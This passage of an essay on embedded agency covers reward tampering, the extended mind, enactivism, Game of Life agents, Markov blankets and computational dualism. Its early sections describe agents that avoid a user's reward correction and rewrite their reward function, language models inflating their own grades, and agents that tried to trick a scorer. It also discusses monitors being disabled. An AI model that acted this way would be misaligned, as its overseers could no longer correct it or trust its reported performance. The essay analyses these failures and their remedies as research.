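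Suppose there are two rocks and one diamond. At each step after it has finished pushing, the agent gets:

- 1 point if it lets the user correct the reward function and brings the diamond;
- 2 points if it avoids the user and brings the rocks;
- 3 points if it sets both numbers to 1 and brings everything.

An agent that maximizes the reward it receives will therefore choose the third course.

One remedy is to have the agent judge its plans by its *current* reward function, even if that function may change later. Everitt and colleagues trace this idea to Jürgen Schmidhuber, who proposed it for Gödel machines, programs that can rewrite any part of their own code. The agent no longer gains by changing both numbers to 1, because its current function still assigns the diamond −1. But if it predicts that a corrected function would make it stop collecting rocks, it has a reason to avoid the user.

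A second version of this agent plans as if it will always follow its current function. It has no reason to avoid the user, so it passes the user's square, gets the correction and collects the diamond. It does what the designer wanted because it is wrong about its own future behaviour. An agent with a more accurate model of itself would resist the correction.

The guarantee for this second agent holds only if the reward function has no other effects. If other agents can read the function, for example, this agent may have an incentive to change it to persuade them that it will cooperate. The agent could instead treat the user's corrections as evidence about what the user really wants. It would then go to the user as soon as possible, but Everitt and colleagues point out that an agent with such a strong incentive to get information might forcefully interrogate the user.

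Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, give a simple proof that tampering with rewards can be an agent's best strategy. They assume that rewards run from 0 to 1, that tampering is always possible and always earns 1, and that honest work earns at most $r$ per step on average, where $r$ is below 1. An agent that tampers at every step gets the highest possible total. Doing honest work at one step instead lowers its expected reward at that step by at least $1-r$, and no later reward can make up the difference, because tampering already earns the maximum at every later step.

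Africa and Ting then trained two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to do tasks and grade their own answers. When a model's own grade was its reward, Llama's average reward for summarizing news articles rose to about 0.95, while an outside measure of quality stayed near 0.05. When the outside measure set the reward, both figures were about 0.2.

Some of that gap has other causes. The outside measure compares a summary's wording with that of a reference summary, so a good summary in different words gets a low score. The model also overrated its summaries by about 0.55 when its grades had no effect on its reward, compared with 0.92 when they did. And it already had access to the grading, because grading was part of its job. The experiment still shows that an agent can tamper without planning to, because the training method strengthened whatever had earned a high reward, and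 high grades always did.

More capable agents have gone further. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that in July 2026, agents in an OpenAI evaluation spent days trying to trick the scorer into accepting cheats.

### The machines side by side

| Machine | Situated? | Has a body? | Models itself as part of the world? | What can go wrong | Which framing explains it |
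|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline reservation system | Yes | No | No | Sells one seat twice | Situated agents |
| Spray-painting robot | No | Yes | No | Misses a door that is out of place | Situated agents |
| The same robot with a heavier spray gun | No | Yes | No | Sags and paints too low | Embodied cognition, loosely |
| Robot with an AIXI-like planner | By Kaelbling's definition, not Brooks's | Yes | No | Drops an anvil on its own computer | Embedded agency |
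| Isolated theorem prover | No | No | Its code, but not its hardware | Chooses badly because of what it proves about itself | Embedded agency |
| Software agent that can reach its scorer | Yes | No | Not necessarily | Raises its score without doing the task | Embedded agency |

Embodied cognition has only one entry in the last column, partly because half of these machines have no body. It would have more in a table of walking robots.

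### Which remedies carry over

The three framings seem to be separate ideas, because a remedy from one doesn't always help with failures that another explains. For example, a body wouldn't help the theorem prover. With hands and a camera, it would still choose its search methods by looking for the same proofs about the same code. It might do better if it tried both methods and timed them, but it can do that on the server without a body.

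A self-model would do little to ground symbols. Suppose the robot vacuum cleaner has a complete description of its own program. It can work out that a 1 in the bumper register makes the wheels reverse, but not which bumper the register is wired to, because the program is the same either way. To find out, it has to bump into something. With a description of the wiring, it could work out that a 1 means "something is pressing the front bumper", but then "front" and "pressing" need a meaning too. Words for the robot's own parts, such as "register", are a partial exception, because the robot can inspect and change the things they refer to.

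The self-model would be useful, however, if a technician moved the wire to the other bumper. The robot could then detect that driving forwards into a wall no longer set the register to 1, and infer that its wiring might be the cause.

A layer of quick reactions like Allen's could protect the robot's computer from the anvil by moving the robot away from anything heavy above it, even though the planner detected no danger. The layer would work only against dangers the designer had foreseen, and only if the planner could not switch it off. An AIXI-like planner would predict no harm from trying to switch off a layer that interfered with its plans.

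Faster reactions wouldn't protect the scoring process, because an agent that rereads the scorer's files before every action has more current information about how to change them. Looking only a short way ahead gives some protection, as the simulated agents that missed the blue square show, but it would also make an agent bad at long tasks. And Africa and Ting's models learned to inflate their grades without having to plan ahead. A separate monitor could quickly stop an agent that opened the scorer's files, as long as the agent couldn't also tamper with the monitor.

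Changing what the agent maximizes, as Everitt and colleagues propose, is more promising, and so is putting the scorer where the agent can't affect it. The second approach means building the separation between agent and reward that the standard picture assumes. Africa and Ting's models inflated their grades less when the grades no longer set the reward, but the researchers warn that a more capable model might still inflate them if it realised people would use the grades to decide whether to deploy it.

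## Where the agent ends and whether one theory can cover all three

Keeping a scorer out of an agent's reach is easier if it is clear where the agent ends. A coding agent may keep its to-do list in the same repository as the program that scores its work, and be able to rewrite both. Sutton and Barto assign to the environment whatever the agent cannot change arbitrarily. Both files could count as part of the agent by that test, and only a separate rule for rewards puts the scorer outside. Sutton and Barto let the modeller's purpose decide most cases. Others have looked for something in the world that determines the boundary, and some of them hope to describe bodies, situations and agents in a single theory.

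### Otto's notebook

Clark and Chalmers (1998), in *The extended mind*, argue that a person's mind can include objects outside the body. They start with the Tetris players who turn a block on the screen to see how it looks. Choosing the button and turning the block takes about 0.3 seconds, while imagining the turn takes about a second. Clark and Chalmers then imagine a player whose brain implant turns an image of the block as fast as the button does. They think the implant's work would clearly be part of the player's thinking. The button does the same job, so they see no reason to treat it differently just because it is outside the skull.

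Gertler separates this argument about processes from a more contentious one about beliefs. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, writes useful information in a notebook that he carries everywhere. He hears about the same exhibition, looks up the address and goes there too. The argument runs as follows:

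1. Inga believes that the museum is on 53rd Street even before she thinks about it, because the information is in her memory, ready to guide her.
2. It counts as a belief because of the role it plays in guiding her, not because of where it is.
3. The address in Otto's notebook plays the same role for Otto.
4. So Otto believes that the museum is on 53rd Street before he looks it up, and the notebook is part of what that belief consists of.
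5. Otto's beliefs are part of his mind, so his mind extends beyond his skin.

Clark and Chalmers also imagine a twin of Otto who is identical from the skin inwards but wrote 51st Street in his notebook by mistake. Otto walks to 53rd Street and the twin walks to 51st. If their beliefs explain where they walk, their beliefs differ, and the only difference between the two men is in their notebooks.

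Step 3 depends on how Otto uses the notebook. He seldom acts without consulting it, can get at it easily, trusts it automatically, and accepted each entry when he wrote it down. A guidebook he consulted once would not qualify. One objection is that Otto has to read his notebook, whereas Inga simply remembers. Clark and Chalmers reply that treating this reading as perception assumes the notebook is outside his mind, which is the very question in dispute. The Terminator in the film sees its memories displayed in front of it, and they are still memories.

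*Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, by Adams and Aizawa, opens with a joke in which a pencil thinks that 2 + 2 = 4 "because it was coupled to the mathematician." As with their bowling ball example, the point is that coupling doesn't make one thing part of another. A rock that someone always carried, used a lot and trusted completely would still not be part of their memory.

Adams and Aizawa think that whether something counts as cognition depends on the kind of process involved. In their view, thinking involves states whose meaning doesn't come from convention. A community can agree that a yellow flag means surrender, but it can't give a group of neurons that meaning by agreement. The words in Otto's notebook get their meaning from convention, as the flag does. Adams and Aizawa also argue that brains process information in ways that notebooks and DVD players do not. They present this as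 a finding about present-day people and tools, which future technology might overturn, and they admit that psychology has no established theory of what makes a process cognitive.

Clark (2006), in *Coupling, Constitution and the Cognitive Kind*, replies that the question is when an object becomes part of a system that thinks, not whether the object thinks by itself. The conditions on Otto's use of the notebook were meant to settle when that happens. Clark also imagines Martians whose brains store pictures of pages they have seen, which they can read later. The words in those pictures get their meaning from convention, yet Clark thinks we would readily count the pictures as part of the Martians' memory.

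The Martians are a good counterexample to the claim that every part of a mind must have its own meaning, but they are less help with step 3. Kirchhoff, in *Extended cognition and constitution*, points out that such arguments depend on how finely one describes the role. If "available to guide action" is enough, a great many objects count as parts of minds, but if the role includes the details of how human memory stores and loses information, Otto's notebook probably doesn't qualify. Clark and Chalmers need a description somewhere in between, and the example doesn't supply one.

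Clark and Chalmers conclude that we should "see agents themselves as spread into the world". A modeller can still draw a boundary around Otto and his notebook, count street signs as observations and walking as an action, and use the standard picture. But moving the boundary changes how we describe tampering. Suppose someone secretly alters "53rd" to "51st" in the notebook. If the boundary is at Otto's skin, he will receive a misleading observation. If it also encloses the notebook, someone has rewritten part of the agent's memory without going through its senses, which AIXI has no way to represent.

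### A boundary that a living thing makes

Enactivists look to biology to decide where the agent ends. *Why Is Anything Conscious?* (Bennett, Welsh and Ciaunica, 2024) describes enactivism as roughly the view that information processing arises through interaction between an organism and its environment. One branch builds on the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela, who held that a living system continually produces itself. A cell's chemistry makes its membrane, and the membrane keeps the chemicals close enough together to go on reacting. If either fails, so does the other, and the cell soon breaks down. The cell therefore has a boundary whether or not anyone is modelling it.

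A living thing's needs also make some things outside it matter to it. Sugar is food for a bacterium that can digest it, and the bacterium swims towards it. A robot vacuum cleaner has no boundary or needs of this kind. A factory made its casing, and the robot can't grow a new one. It has to recharge only because its owner wants clean floors.

This account convincingly explains where an organism ends, but not where thinking ends. Enactivists regard thinking as something an organism does with its surroundings, not something that happens inside the membrane, so a person who works out a sum on paper is thinking partly with the paper. The membrane also doesn't determine which of the molecules that cross it are observations and which only do damage. And a theory that required agents to produce themselves would leave out nearly every machine, including the airline reservation system and the theorem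 prover.

### An agent marked out on a grid

Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, start with a world that contains no agents and then designate part of it as an agent. The world must be universal, meaning that it can carry out any computation if arranged suitably. It must also be local, meaning that what happens at each place depends only on that place and its neighbours, by the same rule everywhere. The Game of Life meets both requirements.

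A cell in the Game of Life depends on its eight neighbours for its next state, and on the 24 cells around it for its state two steps later, because its neighbours have neighbours too. An agent is a group of cells that hold its internal state, together with some input cells and output cells. Let $\Theta$ be the internal cells, $X$ the input cells, and $b^k(\Theta)$ all the cells outside $\Theta$ that can affect it within $k$ steps. The boundary condition is

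$$b^k(\Theta) = X$$

Suppose the internal cells form a 10-by-10 square, and the agent takes two steps of the grid to process each input. Everything that can reach the square in that time lies in a band two cells wide around it, which contains 96 cells. The condition holds if all 96 cells count as input, but fails if the designer counts only the 20 cells along one side, because a glider could come from another side and change the agent's memory without passing through its input.

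When the condition holds, the agent is equivalent to a policy with memory, acting in a partially observable Markov decision process. The agent's next internal state depends only on its current one and its input, so it has fixed rules for updating its memory and choosing its output. The grid's next state depends only on its current state, so the grid is Markov. The agent receives only the input cells, so it observes only part of the grid. This is the model of the vacuum cleaner in the corridor, except that the world now has infinitely many possible states.

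The dualistic picture is therefore a special case. It holds for an agent that is part of its world when everything that can affect the agent's internal state arrives through its input.

A modeller can easily make the condition hold, however, by counting everything around the agent as input. A glider that wrecks the agent's memory is then an observation, and the damaged memory is the agent's new internal state. This description is accurate, but it no longer distinguishes learning from damage. The internal cells also stay in one place, so the model doesn't suit the drifting agents that Orseau and Ring allow.

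Another difference from the corridor is that the vacuum cleaner's model left out the computer that updated its beliefs, whereas here the environment's state is the whole grid, including the agent's own cells. The grid's present state already determines what the agent will do. Someone outside can find out where a different action would have led by overwriting the output cells and letting the grid continue to run. The proof gives the agent no way to do this from inside, so it does not solve the five-and-ten problem.

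### A world that is always bigger

Lewandowski and colleagues wanted this model mainly for a different purpose, which was to study the big world hypothesis. Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton's hypothesis is that the world is bigger than the agent, so an agent may do best to keep adjusting its policy instead of settling on a final one. Researchers usually recreate this condition in experiments by limiting the agent's memory or computing power, but such limits are somewhat arbitrary and make it harder to study what larger agents can do.

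On the grid, an agent's limits follow from its size, so nobody has to impose them. An agent with ten internal cells has $2^{10}$, or 1,024, possible internal states, so if its input stays the same, it must repeat a state within 1,024 updates. A bigger agent can run longer before repeating, but the grid can run computations that never repeat. In the standard picture, by contrast, a designer can keep enlarging an agent until it outgrows a given environment.

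To turn this into a goal for an agent, Lewandowski and colleagues define its interactivity. Let $K$ be the length of the shortest program that produces a sequence. Then

$$\text{interactivity} = K(\text{future}) - K(\text{future} \mid \text{past})$$

where "future" is the agent's inputs and outputs over some number of coming steps. Interactivity is high when the agent's behaviour will be complicated but its past makes that behaviour predictable. For example, three agents might have these values, in bits:

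| Behaviour | $K$(future) | $K$(future given past) | Interactivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats one action | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Acts at random | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Follows a complicated pattern that its past reveals | 400 | 50 | 350 |

Lewandowski and colleagues prove that the highest interactivity an agent can reach rises with its capacity, and that an agent seeking interactivity does worse if it stops learning. The second result is weaker than it sounds for agents on the grid, because they count an agent as having stopped learning only if its internal state never changes again, so a vacuum cleaner that records which squares it has cleaned is still learning.

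Nobody can compute $K$ in general, so the experiment used prediction errors instead. The agent had no environment and observed only its own actions, each a list of 1,000 numbers. A linear predictor forecast those actions. At every step, the agent planned ten actions ahead and compared two copies of the predictor, one frozen and one that kept learning. It then adjusted its policy to widen the gap between their errors. To do well, it had to act in ways that the predictor couldn't yet predict but could soon learn.

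The researchers compared two kinds of neural network as the policy. A deep linear network passes numbers through several layers that only multiply and add. The nonlinear network also replaces negative numbers with zero between layers, which normally makes a network more powerful. The linear network sustained its interactivity by producing a slowly changing wave, and did much better with more layers. The nonlinear network's interactivity collapsed, and its actions showed no predictable pattern.

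The experiment does not show that linear networks are better at adapting. The networks had at most four layers, but planning ten steps ahead made the training behave as if there were 40, which can make it unstable. Lewandowski and colleagues say this could partly explain the gap. The predictor was also linear in both cases, which may have suited a linear policy. The experiment compares learning methods, not ways of being embedded, because these agents were ordinary programs with nothing around them.

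### Markov blankets

Lewandowski and colleagues compare their boundary to a Markov blanket, which separates things by probability instead of position. Judea Pearl introduced the idea in 1988 for reasoning about uncertain evidence. *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues, 2022) adapts one of Pearl's examples, a burglar alarm that detects movement. A burglar or a neighbour's cat can cause the movement. A power surge can also set off the alarm, and two neighbours, Gloria and John, may phone the owner when they hear it.

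The Markov blanket of "movement" consists of its direct causes (the burglar and the cat), its direct effect (the alarm) and the other direct cause of that effect (the surge). Someone who knows about all four learns nothing more about the movement from a phone call. If $b$ is the blanket, $x$ is what it encloses and $y$ is everything else, then

$$p(x, y \mid b) = p(x \mid b)\,p(y \mid b)$$

The neuroscientist Karl Friston and others use such blankets to define agents. According to Friston's free energy principle, living things persist by minimizing variational free energy, roughly the mismatch between what they sense and what they expect. They do this through active inference, either by changing their expectations or by acting on the world, as when a person who feels cold puts on a coat. The senses and muscles form the blanket between the agent's internal states and its surroundings. *One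 person's modus ponens* (2022), which defends the theory, describes a "thing" as a set of states enclosed by a Markov blanket that couples it to its environment.

If this worked, one theory would cover a great deal. The body would provide the blanket, with the situation on one side and the agent's beliefs on the other, and a single quantity would govern perception, learning and action. Bruineberg and colleagues list attempts to apply the theory to the boundaries of the mind, pain, societies and the climate.

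Bruineberg and colleagues mainly object that the argument treats a feature of a scientist's model as a feature of the world. Pearl's blankets are parts of a diagram. The burglar, cat, alarm and power surge that form the blanket of a movement don't physically surround it, and adding a dog to the diagram would change the blanket without changing the house. Friston's blankets are supposed to be actual boundaries, like the membrane of a cell. Bruineberg and colleagues allow that someone might defend this use, but only with philosophical premises that the mathematics doesn't provide.

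*The empire strikes back* (2021) replies that Pearl and Friston use one construct in two mathematical settings. *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle* (Seth, Korbak and Tschantz, 2022) places the two interpretations on a continuum. Both replies may be right about the mathematics. But a modeller could draw one blanket at Otto's skin and another around Otto and his notebook, and if both satisfy the equation, we can't use it to decide which one encloses his mind. *There is no "inference within a model"*, a commentary on Bruineberg and colleagues, likewise argues that neither kind of blanket is the right tool for this dispute.

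*Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (2025) lists several standard criticisms, including that blankets are abundant and that living things exchange matter with their surroundings and have moving boundaries. In response, it allows blankets to change over time. This should help with moving boundaries, but it doesn't obviously reduce the number of blankets a modeller has to choose from.

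Blankets also may not exist where the theory needs them. Suppose the vacuum cleaner hit a chair a minute ago, pushed it aside and stored the collision in its memory. The bumper now reads 0. Someone who knows the present state of the bumper and motors can still learn something about the chair from the robot's memory. The equation therefore fails, even though the memory and the chair have affected each other only through the bumper and motors. *Knitting a Markov blanket is hard when you are out-of-equilibrium* (2022) questions the assumption that a blanket arises wherever inside and outside have no direct connection. *One person's modus ponens* reports a proof of Friston's conjecture about sparsely connected complex systems, but the equation still fails for the robot.

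Even a perfect Markov blanket would not show that the states inside it are beliefs about the world outside. *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle* (2020) examines a six-step argument that they are and finds fault with three of the steps. It adds that later versions of the theory make a different proposal, to which these objections do not apply.

The criticism closest to embedded agency comes from *Redressing the Emperor in Causal Clothing* (2022), which argues that an agent must represent its own boundary to learn from its interventions. Otherwise it can't work out which changes its actions caused. On this view the Markov blanket is "in the eye of the beholder", and the beholder is the agent. The requirement is real, and meeting it would help the vacuum cleaner with the moved chair. But it isn't enough for Emmy, because the agent in the five-and-ten problem could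 know exactly where it ended and still find the spurious proof.

### Computational dualism

Bennett (2023), in *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence*, applies embodied and enactive ideas to AIXI. The argument starts from the universal machine $U$ in AIXI's formula. A program's length depends on which universal machine runs it, so AIXI's starting weights also depend on the machine. The choice of machine hardly matters for prediction, because a predictor sees what happens next whatever it predicted, and changing the machine adds only a limited number of errors. But with a badly chosen prior, AIXI may never come to act optimally. Jan Leike and Hutter showed that AIXI counts as the most intelligent agent only on a measure that uses the same universal machine as AIXI.

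Bennett thinks this reveals a wider mistake, "computational dualism", which treats software as a mind and hardware as its body. Bennett compares the machine that interprets a program to the pineal gland, which Descartes believed turned mental events into physical ones. In Bennett's informal notation, the usual arrangement is $f_3(f_2(f_1))$, where $f_1$ is the software, $f_2$ the interpreter and $f_3$ the world. How well the software performs depends on $f_2(f_1)$, so it makes no sense to call $f_1$ intelligent by itself. If a technician changed a vacuum cleaner's processor so that the instruction for "forwards" turned the wheels backwards, an excellent cleaning program would become useless even though the program itself had not changed.

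Bennett would write $f_2(f_3(f_1))$ instead. Here the interpreter is the laws of nature, the world runs on those laws as software runs on a computer, and the mind is subject to the world. The formal version has no separate agent. It begins with the possible states of the environment and treats a fact as the set of states in which it is true. A particular body or computer involves only a finite list of facts, called its vocabulary. A statement is any combination of those facts that can be true together. A task consists of some inputs and the correct ways of completing them, and Bennett uses "policy" to mean a statement that rules out the incorrect ones.

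Suppose a vacuum cleaner's vocabulary has three facts: something is pressing the bumper, the kitchen light is on, and the wheels are reversing. It has hit things only with the light on, and reversing was correct each time, so the policies "reverse" and "reverse with the light on" both fit its experience. "Reverse" is part of four possible statements, because each of the other two facts can be present or absent, while "reverse with the light on" is part of only two. Bennett calls the policy that is part of more statements "weaker" and recommends choosing the weakest one that fits, which in this case is "reverse" and also works when the light is off.

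Weakness replaces AIXI's preference for short programs. Bennett relies on an earlier proof that weakness gives the best chance of generalizing if every task is equally likely. That assumption serves much the same purpose as AIXI's prior, and someone who expects some tasks more than others has no reason to accept it. Weakness also depends on the vocabulary, and a modeller could list the facts about one computer or about the computer and the room it is in. Bennett sees little point in preserving the distinction between agent and environment, but choosing which facts to list is similar to choosing where the agent ends.

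Bennett also derives an upper bound on intelligence. Reaching it requires both the best vocabulary and the weakest correct policy, which no finite machine can achieve. Bennett takes the results to suggest that artificial general intelligence will be safer and more limited than people have theorised. That goes well beyond what the bound supports, because it doesn't show how far people are below the limit, and a machine could be dangerous without reaching it.

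Bennett is right that software does nothing without hardware, but a theory can recognize this without putting the agent inside its world. Russell and Subramanian had already scored each program together with the machine that runs it, and their agent was still outside its environment. Agreeing on one universal machine would not put AIXI inside its world either, because AIXI would still have no hypothesis in which that machine could break.

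Bennett's formal alternative does better on this point because it treats everything about the agent as also an aspect of the environment. It describes body and situation in the same terms, which makes it a serious attempt at a single theory. It explains much less about choice. In the five-and-ten problem, the input would be two bills on a table, and the correct outputs would be those in which the agent takes the ten. "Take the ten" would then be a correct policy, but only because whoever wrote the task had already decided so. In the original problem, the agent has to work this out for itself while knowing its own code. That difficulty can't arise in Bennett's formalism, which specifies inputs and outputs but leaves out the reasoning that connects them.

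Later work by Bennett and colleagues comes closer to self-reference. It defines a "causal identity" as a policy for recognizing a particular individual's interventions. An organism with a causal identity for itself can distinguish collisions it caused from those it didn't, and more elaborate versions let it predict how others will predict it. This is the kind of self-model that *Redressing the Emperor in Causal Clothing* calls for. But it classifies what the organism does, and an agent choosing between actions also needs to know about the ones it won't take. Demski and Garrabrant's agent that always goes left could recognize all the effects of its own actions and still not know what would happen if it went right.
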